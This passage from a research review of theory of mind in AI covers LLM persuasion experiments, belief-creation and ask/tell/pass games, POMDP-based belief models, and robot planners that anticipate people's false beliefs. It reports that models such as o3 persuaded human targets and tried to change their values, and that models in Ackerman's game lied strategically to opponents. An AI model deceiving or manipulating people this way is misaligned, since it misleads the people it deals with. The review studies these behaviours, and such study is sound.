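| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the target's beliefs, although people often succeeded. People asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the target knew or wanted and then revealed 2.5 facts, whereas o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3, so some of the facts it revealed were probably harmful.

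When the targets were human, however, o3 persuaded about half of those with assigned values in the hidden condition, even though it asked them only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders was too small to be statistically reliable in the hidden condition, but it was reliable in the revealed condition with both kinds of human target.

Moore and colleagues checked what the program would have chosen after the same conversations. In the games with assigned values and hidden beliefs, it would have sided with the persuader only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. So most of the persuasion didn't depend on revealing exactly the right facts. Human targets often volunteered what they wanted to know. If two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, whereas a person might switch to please the persuader. In the final experiment, persuaders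 could also change what people valued. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

In the games with assigned values, the targets' choices were almost never worse for them than the program's would have been, and in 19% of cases they were better, so the targets weren't simply gullible. The experiments with people are small, and the figure of 94% comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 413 games with assigned values and 224 of 422 with real values because the target's first choice didn't match those values.

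Success at persuading people is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons about beliefs, since a steady supply of plausible arguments can be enough. But when o3 could see what the target program knew and wanted, it used that information well, picking a winning set of facts in 65% of games, compared with 22% for people and at most 7.5% for random choice. To do that, it had to combine what the target already knew with what each new fact would change. Its clearest weakness is in finding out what the target believes. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have succeeded by matching facts to preferences, without a causal understanding of the target's mind. They acknowledge that the results can't settle what mechanism it used, and that its failure in the hidden condition may reflect poor planning or a program that was unusually unhelpful in conversation.

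### Playing Anne's part

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) require a model to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, much as Anne gives Sally a false belief by moving the marble. The model can't talk to anyone, so it can't succeed through charm or persistence, as a persuader can in a conversation.

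For example, the goal might be for Olivia to believe a laptop is in the break room while it is really in reception and she is in the cafeteria. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. If it moved the laptop before she left, she would see this and the plan would fail. Some tasks combine up to three such goals, and some involve second-order beliefs, such as making one person wrong about what another believes.

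Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions. They wrote a story in which the goal comes about and asked the model where everything was and who believed what. It passed only if it answered every question correctly. This makes it possible to compare recognising a false belief with creating the same kind of false belief. Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved at least one false belief, with these results:

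| Who did the tasks | Answered all the questions | Created the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| People | Not tested | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Of these four models, Gemini was the best at answering questions and the worst at acting. GPT-5 was about equally good at both. In 74 tasks it created the right beliefs but got a question about them wrong, and in 62 it did the reverse. The gap between recognising a belief and acting on it therefore varies between models and between tests, since GPT-5 has a large gap in the SimpleToM stories and none here.

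One likely reason is that the tasks make it obvious that beliefs matter. The goal names the belief the model has to create, whereas nothing in the story about the chips draws attention to what Mary knows. The rules are also simple. Characters notice everything that happens in the room they are in and nothing that happens elsewhere, and they always go where the model sends them. A table of where each person last saw each object would be enough for many of the first-order goals but not for the second-order ones, on which the newer models did no worse.

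The human result comes from 40 people recruited online, who moved pictures on a screen and had one attempt at each task. They had passed two practice tasks but may have had little reason to try hard. Their success varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hotel, a hospital and a military base, which suggests that GPT-5 depended more on the details of the wording. Both GPT-5 and the participants did better at giving people true beliefs than false ones.

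### Ask, tell or pass

These tasks make clear that the model has to create a false belief. In ordinary life, an agent usually has to notice for itself that someone is mistaken and decide whether to act. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, designed a game that requires this decision. The model watches its teammate and two opponents enter and leave a room and move objects between containers. It then learns that one of the players, possibly itself, will have to name what is in a certain container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before that player answers, the model can tell someone what is in the container, ask someone what is in it, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, but passing does not.

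If the teammate left before somebody replaced the ball in the bag with a banana, the model should tell her what is in the bag, because half a point is better than none. If she already has the right answer, telling her loses half a point. The test therefore includes both cases, a comparison like the one Ullman's transparent bag provided. A model that always tells its teammate what is in the container will score 50%, because it is right only when she is mistaken.

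Ackerman tested 28 models, including recent versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini from 2026. Some had to name their action immediately, while others could first reason in writing. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Newer models matched people at acting on what others knew or believed, but many still tended to tell a teammate something she already knew. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect at every task. The comparison group was only ten people recruited through online AI alignment groups, so it shows that people can do the tasks, but not how well people in general do them.

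Ackerman also asked some of the models direct questions about the same scenes. Without written reasoning, they correctly named their mistaken teammate's belief 99.7% of the time. But when models had to decide whether to tell a teammate or pass, depending on whether her belief was true or false, they averaged 64.3% correct. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and believed, they averaged 97.4%. The list helped much as the reminder did in the SimpleToM stories. Written reasoning seems to help in the same way, since models often use it to work out who knows what before they choose.

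Another result suggests that the successful models were keeping track of beliefs. Ackerman lengthened some stories with irrelevant events and complicated others with extra changes in what people knew. For models without written reasoning, the irrelevant events made little consistent difference, but the extra changes in knowledge led to more errors. A model that relied on a superficial feature of the story would have no obvious reason to show this pattern.

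Models that could reason in writing also lied to opponents more often, and the better ones lied when it was to their advantage. A convincing lie loses the player half a point, but it can deprive the other team of a whole point if the opponent was about to give the right answer. If the opponent is already mistaken, the lie only wastes half a point. A player therefore has to know whether the opponent's belief is true to decide whether to lie. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, which may be due to how the companies trained them rather than a loss of ability.

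The models had the most trouble recognising that they themselves might be mistaken. In some scenes, the model puts an object in a container and then leaves the room while others are still inside. It should consider that somebody may have changed the contents and ask its teammate, who knows. Without written reasoning, no model, old or new, did this much better than chance. Under the game's rules, though, asking is worthwhile only if a change is more likely than not, so a model that passed instead of asking might have thought that the object was probably still there. That can't explain why models also did poorly, with 61.5% correct, when Ackerman asked them directly about their own knowledge. Some recent models reached the human level when they could reason in writing, but a model that answers immediately may, like the robot Pepper, "correct" a teammate who is right.

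## How does another agent's false belief enter a decision?

A model deciding whether to tell its teammate what is in the bag needs to know what she believes is in it to predict her answer, and what is really in it to tell whether that answer will earn a point. The same is true of any decision about a mistaken agent. The model has to predict what the agent will do from the agent's belief, then work out the result from the true state of the world.

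### The decision rule

Suppose a robot has to choose an action *a*, such as speaking or staying silent, after which Sally will do something, *x*. The robot may be unsure about the state of the world *s*, Sally's belief *b* and her goal *g*, so it gives a probability to each combination of the three. It should then choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s, b, g) · π(x | b, g, a) · U(s, a, x)

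The sum covers every combination of *s*, *b*, *g* and *x*. Sally's policy, *π*, gives the probability that she does *x*, given her belief, her goal and what the robot has just done or told her. The true state is not one of its inputs, because she can't act on a fact she doesn't know. *U* is the value of the result if she does *x* when the world is really in state *s*. It doesn't include her belief, because believing that the marble is in the basket doesn't put it there.

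A robot that puts its own belief into *π* instead of Sally's will expect her to go straight to the box, so it will see little reason to warn her. The opposite mistake is to judge the result by her belief. The robot would then correctly predict that she will open the basket, but wrongly expect her to find the marble there. Leonardo avoided both errors by using its partner's store of beliefs to interpret his actions and its own store to plan its help.

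Under the rule, a true belief matters only for what Sally will do with it. If she is wrong about the colour of the box as well as the place of the marble, correcting her about the colour saves her no time. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) makes the same point about speakers in general. A speaker who only tries to make the listener's beliefs accurate has no notion of relevance, so the paper models one who chooses words by the expected value of the actions the listener will take after hearing them.

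### Acting without seeing everything

The rule above covers one choice. For a series of choices, researchers usually use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of states *S* and a set of actions *A*;
- a transition function *T(s, a, s′)*, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a set of observations and an observation function *O(s′, a, o)*, the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to state *s′*;
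- a reward function *R(s, a)*.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the world got there. After acting and observing, the agent updates its belief:

b′(s′) = k · O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum covers every earlier state *s*, and *k* makes the new probabilities add up to one. The agent works out which states its action could have led to, then gives more weight to those in which its actual observation was likely. It can then discard the individual observations, since the updated belief contains everything in them that matters for its choices.

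The value of a belief is the most reward the agent can expect from it:

V(b) = max [ Σ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(o | a, b) · V(b′) ]

The maximum is over actions. The first part is the immediate reward, and the second is the value of the beliefs the agent may hold next. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) illustrates this with a standard puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door to the prize and loses 100 if it opens the door to the tiger. It can instead listen for a growl, which loses one point, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. If it has only one action left, opening a door is better than listening only when the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger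 is. After one growl it is 85% sure, and opening the other door would lose 6.5 points on average. After a second growl from the same side it is 97% sure, and opening the other door would gain about 6.7 points on average.

Sally could follow these equations perfectly and still have a false belief. Assigning a 95% probability to the basket is reasonable if marbles rarely move, but it will mislead her when Anne has moved her marble. A model can therefore represent an agent as mistaken without treating it as irrational.

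### From actions back to beliefs

An observer can run a model of an agent's planning in reverse to infer the agent's beliefs and goals from its actions. This method, called inverse planning, assumes that the agent acts roughly rationally and looks for the beliefs and goals that would best explain what it did. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) used it to infer beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added what the agent sees and tested the model against human judgements.

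For a single action, their model is

P(b₀, b₁, g, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, g) · P(b₁ | o, b₀) · P(o | s) · P(b₀, g, s)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The rightmost term is the observer's starting probability for each combination of the agent's initial belief *b₀*, its goal *g* and the state of the world *s*. The terms to its left give what the agent would see in that state, *o*, and how this would change its belief to *b₁*. The term next to ∝ is the probability that an agent with belief *b₁* and goal *g* would choose the action *a*. The model assumes that the agent usually, but not always, chooses the action it considers best.

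In one scene, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides the only other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees a Lebanese truck, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and falsely believed that the Mexican truck was behind the building. The model gives the same answer, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. Walking around the building makes sense only if he hoped to find something he liked better than Korean food, and he rejected the Lebanese truck when he saw it.

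Sixteen people watched 73 such scenes. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was behind the building. In a second experiment, 176 people knew which of three food carts the agent preferred but couldn't see where the carts were, and had to work this out from the agent's path. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with their model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations:

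| Model | What he wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row gives the results when the model replaces the agent's belief with the true state. Its judgements about beliefs then have no relation to people's, and its judgements about desires get worse too. If the student had known that the Mexican truck was absent, he would have had no reason to walk around the building, so the model has to explain the walk some other way.

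The last row is a problem for the full model because a set of movement rules that included no beliefs predicted the belief ratings about as well. However, Baker and colleagues fitted ten parameters to people's ratings to get this result, and the rules did much worse on the other two questions. The cart experiment is therefore better evidence that people consider others' beliefs in their reasoning even when nobody asks about them.

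These correlations show that the model judges as people do, not that it judges correctly. The student was an animated triangle, with no real beliefs to check the judgements against. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may overestimate how rational others are, and a robot that copied people's judgements would do the same.

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extends the team's earlier model of a key-collecting player who always knew where everything was. In the new version, the player can go to a box expecting a key and find it empty. The model's judgements again correlated highly with people's, including judgements about false beliefs. To connect probabilities to ordinary words, the researchers fitted thresholds to people's ratings. Someone "believes" a thing if she gives it a probability of at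 least 75%, thinks it "must" be so at 95%, and thinks it "might" be so at 20%. By this standard, if Sally has heard Anne giggling and gives the basket only a 60% chance of holding the marble, she doesn't quite believe it is there.

### Should the robot speak?

Suppose Sally has just come back into the room and the robot knows that the marble is in the box. It couldn't see whether she was watching through the window when Anne moved it, and puts the chance that she missed the move at 0.7. If she missed it, she will search the basket sooner or later and waste 60 seconds. She is also on the phone, and interrupting her would cost the equivalent of 50 seconds. If the robot stays silent, the expected loss is

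0.7 × 60 = 42 seconds

This is less than 50, so it should stay silent.

Sally then walks to the basket. The robot expects her to do this with probability 0.9 if she is mistaken. If she isn't, the probability is 0.1, since she might want something else that is in there. By Bayes's rule, the chance that she is mistaken is now

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95

The expected loss from silence rises to about 57 seconds, so the robot should speak. Only the robot's evidence about Sally's belief has changed. The marble hasn't moved since she came in, and her belief and the loss from an interruption are the same as before.

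The robot would also have done better, on average, to wait for this evidence. A robot that speaks at once loses 50 seconds, and one that never speaks loses 42 on average. If it waits and speaks only when Sally walks to the basket, it interrupts her 66% of the time and fails to correct a mistaken Sally 7% of the time, for an average loss of 37.2 seconds. Listening for the tiger is worthwhile for the same reason.

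This assumes that speaking still saves the full 60 seconds after she has set off. If she has already walked for 10 seconds, speaking saves at most 50. Multiplying that by the chance that she is mistaken gives an expected saving of about 48 seconds, which is too little to justify speaking. The robot should therefore stay silent throughout, because its evidence is too weak before she moves and arrives too late once she has walked that far. To be justified, speaking would have to happen within about 7.6 seconds of her setting off.

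If a robot assumes that Sally knows what it knows, it assigns zero probability to her being mistaken and so never does this calculation.

An assistant that has done nothing so far may treat its own inaction as evidence that the person doesn't need help, as Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Their assistant avoids this error by drawing conclusions only from what the person does. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals the person might have. However, its model assumes that the person plans from the true state, so it cannot represent her as having a false belief.

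### Models inside models

In the example, only the robot reasons about the other agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework, the interactive POMDP, can also represent Sally reasoning about the robot.

An ordinary POMDP treats other agents as noise. If Sally sometimes moves things, the transition function includes some chance that things move, and the robot learns nothing about her from watching her. In an interactive POMDP, the hidden state is a pair, made up of the state of the world *s* and a model *m* of the other agent. The model can include the agent's beliefs, reward function and way of perceiving the world. The expected reward for an action is then

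ER(s, m, a) = Σ R(s, a, x) · P(x | m)

where the sum covers the other agent's possible actions *x*. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow rewards to depend on the other agent's model as well, but say that usually only the physical state will matter. In that case the formula divides the work in the same way as the decision rule, with the model predicting the action and the true state fixing the reward.

At each step, the robot updates its belief about the pair:

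1. For each model of Sally it considers possible, it predicts what she did.
2. It works out how her action and its own changed the world.
3. It works out what she would have observed, and updates the belief inside her model accordingly.
4. It gives more weight to the pairs that fit what it has observed itself.

The third step has the same function as Leonardo's visibility filter, but it uses probabilities, so the robot can consider several possibilities for what Sally saw.

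The framework assumes that agents can neither observe each other's models nor change them directly. So to give Sally a false belief, Anne has to change something that Sally will observe, or change the world while Sally isn't looking.

Sally may have a model of the robot too, and that model may contain the robot's model of her, and so on without end. Nobody can compute an exact solution for infinitely many layers, so in practice researchers fix a level:

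- A level-0 agent has beliefs about the world and treats other agents as noise.
- A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents. It can represent Sally's mistake about the marble.
- A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents. It can represent Sally's mistake about what the robot thinks.

The observer in the food-truck model is at level 1. An agent at any level can fail to predict another agent that reasons more deeply.

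Even a few levels require a lot of computation. If the robot considers *M* models at each level, it has to solve on the order of *Mˡ* POMDPs for *l* levels, so ten models and three levels mean about a thousand. Solving even one POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm keeps the solving time manageable as the problem grows. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

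Keeping track of another agent's beliefs also takes a lot of computation. In the two-player version of the tiger game, each player hears a growl from the left or right on each turn, along with a creak from the left door, a creak from the right door, or silence, which makes six possible observations. Neither player knows what the other has heard, so after five turns, any of 7,776 sequences of observations could have shaped the other's belief.

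Researchers therefore use approximations. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, represent the possible beliefs at each level with a limited number of samples. This makes beliefs easier to track but doesn't reduce the number of policies the agent has to compare.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the calculation with training. The researchers used a version of Overcooked in which two cooks must agree on one of three salads without talking. They wrote several fixed level-0 policies, trained a set of level-1 partners to adapt to them, and then trained a level-2 robot to work with those partners. In a study with 25 people, the resulting agents completed more tasks than agents trained by other methods, and people found them more responsive. But the robot never calculates what its partner believes. It compresses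 their shared history into a list of numbers, much as ToMnet does, and needs to learn from that history which salad the partner favours and how the partner adapts. The study shows that training in levels helps with partners who adapt, but it doesn't show whether such training helps with partners who are mistaken.

### A learner that tracks what its teacher thinks it knows

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, use the interactive POMDP to track beliefs but not to plan, which avoids most of the computation. Their agent is a pupil, and the false belief is its teacher's belief about what the pupil has learned.

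The teacher sorts cards into two bins by a secret rule, such as "red in bin 1, blue in bin 2". Under this rule, green cards can go in either bin, and the number, shape and fill of the symbols don't matter. After each card, the learner makes a statement about the rule, and the teacher ends the session when she thinks the learner has learned it. Because she knows the rule, the teacher may keep placing red and blue cards, forget that the learner still can't rule out that shape matters, and so overestimate what the learner knows.

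The level-2 learner separately tracks what it believes about the rule, what the teacher probably thinks it believes, and which biases might explain the difference. It considers teachers who judge by resemblance to the rule and teachers who look for confirmation of what they expect, and gives more weight to the kinds who would have placed the cards it has seen. By default, it makes one statement about something it is unsure of. If it detects a large enough gap between what it knows and what the teacher thinks it knows, it adds a statement about the gap, such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", followed by another class it can't yet exclude.

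Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, excluding three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed. Each person taught the level-2 learner and two learners that had no model of the teacher. Like the level-2 learner, these two sometimes made two statements, so that they would not be at a disadvantage merely for saying less. One did so whenever the level-2 model would have, and the other did so at random.

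The main measure was how much information each card gave the learner, compared with the best card available. After two statements, people chose more informative cards for the level-2 learner than for either of the others. One of those two also made two statements whenever the level-2 model would have, so the content of the level-2 learner's statements must have mattered as well as their timing. Timing also had its own effect, since after single statements, which were of the same kind for all three learners, the two that used the model's timing received better cards than the one with random timing. People also rated the level-2 learner's feedback as more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others).

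Most of the other measures showed little difference. The researchers found weak evidence that people needed fewer cards and made fewer premature attempts to stop. They found no reliable difference in how long people thought about each card, how long the sessions took, how many cards people placed after the learner already knew the rule, or how confident they felt. Many participants couldn't tell the learners apart. The study measured how people taught, not whether the learner correctly inferred their beliefs, so it can't show how often a detected false belief was real.

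The learner uses a threshold rule instead of solving the interactive POMDP. It multiplies the size of the gap by the probabilities it gives to the beliefs involved, and speaks if the result exceeds a threshold that the researchers chose by trial. It doesn't work out which card the teacher would place next with or without the remark. In the marble example, a similar rule would have the agent speak whenever Sally's error is large and likely enough, regardless of how much harm the interruption does or how much time it saves. That works in a card game where an extra remark does no harm.

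### An assistant for forgetful users

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, built an assistant that weighs the consequences. Their simulated users make rational choices from faulty memories, like someone who looks for a phone in several odd places because they have forgotten where they last used it.

The user moves through a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the user must remember it and go to the arm of the T that holds the same object. At every step, each memory of having seen the object disappears with probability *θ*. The user works out its belief from its remaining memories, then follows the best policy for someone with that memory. With *θ* at 0, it looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At 0.4 it stays to look several times, at 0.7 it sometimes walks back to check again, and at 1 it guesses without looking.

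The assistant sees the maze and the user's moves, but not *θ* or the user's memories. It keeps a set of candidate values for *θ* and, for each one, a set of memories the user might now have. After each move, it calculates how likely that move was under each candidate and gives more weight to the candidates under which it was more likely. The average error in its estimate of *θ* fell by 90% within 45 steps. Different memories can produce the same behaviour, so for a while it couldn't tell a user with a *θ* of 0.4 from one with a *θ* of 0.6.

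The assistant can do nothing, remind the user of something it saw earlier for a small cost, or suggest a move for a larger one. Its reward at each step is

r(s, x) − c(a)

where *r* is the reward for the user's action *x* in the true state *s*, and *c* is the cost of the help. The user's belief determines *x*, so the assistant applies the whole decision rule over a series of steps. After training, it rarely interrupted users with a *θ* of 0.3 or less. It gave reminders and suggestions to moderately forgetful ones, often just before they had to turn. At 0.9 and above it mostly suggested moves, because those users would forget a reminder at once.

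Of the systems described here, this one connects a user's belief most completely to a decision about helping, but its test was easy. All the users were simulations that behaved exactly as the assistant's model assumed. They always believed a reminder, and followed a suggested move only when they were unsure what to do. Under this rule, a person who is confidently wrong would ignore the suggestion, so the assistant would have to change her belief first. The experiment hardly tests this case, because a user who forgets the ball is unsure where to go rather than mistaken about it. The mathematics also allows for false memories, and an experiment with users who remember a key instead of a ball would be closer to the problem of Sally's marble.

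### What the models have to be told

Each of these models chooses among possibilities that its designers supplied. Baker and colleagues listed every arrangement of the trucks, along with a grid of possible desires and initial beliefs. Zhu and colleagues gave their assistant the user's goal, how the maze works and how memories fade, so it had to infer only one number. Callaghan and colleagues gave their learner every possible rule and had it infer two biases. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* accordingly describes the food-truck model as successful at least in constrained settings, where there are few possible beliefs and desires.

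Longer lists soon become unmanageable. Ying and colleagues generate possible beliefs by distributing *k* equal portions of probability among *n* states, which gives

(n + k − 1)! / (k! · (n − 1)!)

possible beliefs. Three states and three portions give 10. Ten states and ten portions give 92,378, and the observer has to combine each of them with every goal and every starting state.

A list that omits the right explanation causes a different problem, because Bayes's rule then divides all the probability among the wrong ones. In the marble example, the 0.1 covers every reason Sally might have to go to the basket other than the marble. If the designer forgot that she keeps her keys there and set this figure to zero, the robot would be certain that she was mistaken. If the true figure were 0.5, the chance that she was mistaken would be 0.81 and the expected loss from silence about 48 seconds,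 so the robot ought to stay quiet. The same ambiguity between what someone believes and what she wants arises in any attempt to infer preferences from behaviour.

The model must also represent how people update their beliefs. Most of these models assume that a person notices everything in her line of sight and draws the right conclusions from it. Zhu and colleagues allow for imperfect memory and Callaghan and colleagues for imperfect reasoning, but in both cases the designers had to specify the weakness beforehand.

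Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, hand this work to a language model. It reads a story, proposes a few things the character might believe or want, and estimates each of the probabilities in the Bayesian calculation. If the answer is still uncertain, the program adds another mental state or looks further back in the story. It prefers the model *M* with the highest score,

U(M) = −H − α · |M|

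where *H* measures how uncertain the answer is, |*M*| is the number of mental states in the model, and *α* sets the price of each one. The method did better than earlier ones on several theory-of-mind benchmarks, and it frees the designer from writing a new list for every situation. But the score rewards confidence, and a model can be confident because it has left something out. If the language model doesn't think of Sally's keys, the program will be sure that she is looking for the marble, and will see no reason to consider anything else.

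## When should a robot correct a false belief, and can it plan ahead for one?

In the marble example, Anne caused Sally's false belief, and the robot only had to decide whether to correct it. But a robot that shares a task with people also causes false beliefs whenever it changes something they can't see. Because it knows what it is about to do, it may be able to prevent these beliefs instead of correcting them later.

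### Salt in the water

*Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) gives an example in which a person and a robot cook pasta together. A pot of water is on the stove and the pasta is in the next room. The robot has to turn on the stove, the person has to fetch the pasta and pour it in, and either of them can salt the water. The robot also has to clean the counter, which is not part of the person's task. Suppose the person goes to fetch the pasta before anyone has salted the water, and the robot salts it while she is away. She can't see the salt when she comes back, so she may add more.

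The robot could use three different abilities here:

- It can react to her false belief. When she reaches for the salt, it tells her that the water is already salted.
- It can foresee that its own unseen action will create the false belief. Before it touches the salt, it works out what she will see on her return and what she will do next.
- It can choose a plan that prevents the false belief, such as cleaning the counter first and adding the salt once she is back.

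To react to a person's mistake, a robot needs only a record of what she believes now, like the one Leonardo kept for its partner. To foresee the mistake, the robot has to update that record for events that haven't happened yet. To prevent it, the robot also has to compare several possible futures.

| Option | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Add the salt now and tell her when she returns | The robot gets the work done while she is away | It interrupts her, and she has to hear and believe it |
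| Add the salt when she can see it | She needs no explanation | Unless the robot has other work to do first, dinner is late |
| Add the salt now and speak only if she reaches for more | The robot avoids needless remarks | It may be too slow to stop her |
| Add the salt now and say nothing | She hears no remarks at all | This works only if her mistake is harmless |

Acting in view also means she doesn't have to trust the robot. In the study with the coloured balls, most people trusted their own memory over Pepper's correction, but they would hardly have doubted a swap they had watched. The robot should say nothing about the counter. If it cleans the counter while she is away, she will wrongly believe that the counter is still dirty, but she wasn't going to clean it anyway.

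### A planner with two sets of beliefs

Favier and colleagues built a planner that makes these choices before the cooking starts. It searches through possible sequences of actions. At every step, it stores both the true value of each fact, which the robot is assumed to know, and the value the person believes. It also has a model of each agent's task, which breaks the job into steps and lists the alternatives. The robot can't control the person, so the plan branches wherever she has a choice, and the planner prepares a response for each branch.

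Every fact has a place and one of two observability types. Anyone in the kitchen can see whether the stove is on, so that fact is *observable*. Whether there is salt in the water is *inferable*, which means that a person learns it only by adding the salt or watching someone else do so. (She could also taste the water, but the planner tries to spare her that.) Two rules then update her beliefs after each action:

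- If she performed the action, or was in the same place as the robot just before or after it, she learns all its effects. Favier and colleagues call being in the same place *co-presence*.
- She also learns every observable fact about the place where she is now.

All her other beliefs stay as they were. She has a false belief whenever her value for a fact differs from the true one, but the robot responds only if the difference is relevant. To test this, the planner runs the model of her task twice, once with her beliefs and once with the true facts. If *T* is what she still has to do, *b* is what she believes and *s* is the true state, the false belief is relevant when

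Next(T, b) ≠ Next(T, s)

where *Next* gives the actions she might take next. It is also relevant if the actions are the same but would have different results. A person who thinks the water is unsalted will add salt, while one who knows the truth will pour in the pasta, so her mistake about the salt is relevant. Her mistake about the counter changes nothing she does.

When the planner finds a relevant false belief, it looks for the smallest set of facts that would remove the problem if the robot told them to the person. It tries correcting one fact, then two, and so on. If the problem comes from a single inferable fact that the robot changed out of the person's sight, the planner also traces the false belief back to that action and creates a second branch, in which the robot delays the action until the person is present.

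In the pasta example, this produces three plans. If the person salts the water before she leaves, the robot never needs to speak. If she fetches the pasta first, the robot can either salt the water while she is away and tell her, or wait and do it in front of her. The robot doesn't mention the stove in any of the plans, because she can see that it is on.

The researchers tested the planner on 1,536 simulated problems, divided equally among cooking pasta, packing boxes of balls and servicing a car. In seven out of eight problems, the person started with at least one false belief. The new planner solved every problem. The group's previous planner, which had no general rules for updating beliefs, solved 18.7% of them. It solved all those in which the person started with true beliefs, but only 7.1% of the others.

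This comparison shows that the belief rules are necessary, but a robot that announced everything the person had missed might also have solved every problem. The relevance test is meant to avoid unnecessary announcements. More than 87.5% of the problems involved a false belief at some point, while the robot spoke in 72.6% of the plans, or 68.1% when it could also delay its actions. The planner kept a delay only if it didn't make the person wait.

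The test is also cruder than the comparison used to decide whether to interrupt Sally. It flags any false belief that changes the person's next action, even if the change does no harm, and it treats every remark as equally burdensome. Favier and colleagues leave weighing good and bad effects to future work.

The rules for updating beliefs are simple too. If the person wrongly believes the pasta is in the kitchen, in the model she still believes it after walking in and not finding it, because the planner has no way to represent "the pasta is not here". The robot therefore has to tell her. The planner also assumes that someone who leaves the room is sure that nothing changes while she is away.

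### When the person knows that she missed something

A cook who has left a robot alone with a pot of water would probably wonder whether the robot has added the salt. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) describes a planner that represents this uncertainty. Like Pepper's logic, it uses possible worlds, and it adds one for each thing the cook thinks the robot might have done in her absence. It therefore also needs a model of how she expects the robot to behave.

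Their main example involves coloured cubes on two tables. The person and the robot have to put the cubes from each table into a separate box, but either box can be used for either table. While the person fetches a white cube from the far table, the robot puts a red cube from the near table into box 1. As far as she knows, the red cube could still be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2, so the planner keeps four worlds. When she returns, she can see that the table and the robot's hand are empty, which leaves the two worlds where the cube is in a box.

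If the boxes are transparent, she can also see where the red cube is, but if they are opaque, she doesn't know which box to use for the white one. The planner assumes she acts only if her next action would work in every world she considers possible, so it predicts that she will ask or wait. The robot can tell her that box 2 is empty. If it is still holding a second cube from the near table, it can instead put that cube into box 1 while she watches, so that she can infer the red one is there too.

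The 2023 planner can't represent her as unsure. It would treat her as wrongly certain that both boxes were still empty, and would make the robot speak as soon as she came back.

The extra worlds make planning much slower. If the robot has *m* options at each step and can take up to *K* steps while the person is away, the planner may have to consider on the order of *mᴷ* possibilities. Shekhar and colleagues tested the planner on the cubes and on a cooking task in which the robot washes and seasons vegetables while the person fetches spices. The solutions to all the problems below included communication.

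| Problem | Most steps the robot can take alone | States explored | Most worlds in one state | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes, opaque boxes | 2 | 236 | 4 | 14 seconds |
| Three cubes, opaque boxes | 2 | 2,003 | 7 | 16 minutes |
| Three cubes, opaque boxes | 4 | 5,607 | 14 | 3.5 hours |
| Cooking | 2 | 603 | 3 | 38 seconds |
| Cooking | 4 | 1,800 | 5 | 9 minutes |

With transparent boxes, the robot didn't need to communicate, and planning was somewhat faster. The researchers didn't compare running times with the 2023 planner, which uses a simpler representation. The robot plans before the task begins, but taking 3.5 hours to plan for three cubes is too slow for a real kitchen. The experiments also involved no people, so they can't show whether someone who returns to the table considers the possible worlds that the planner predicts.

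### Why planning with beliefs is hard

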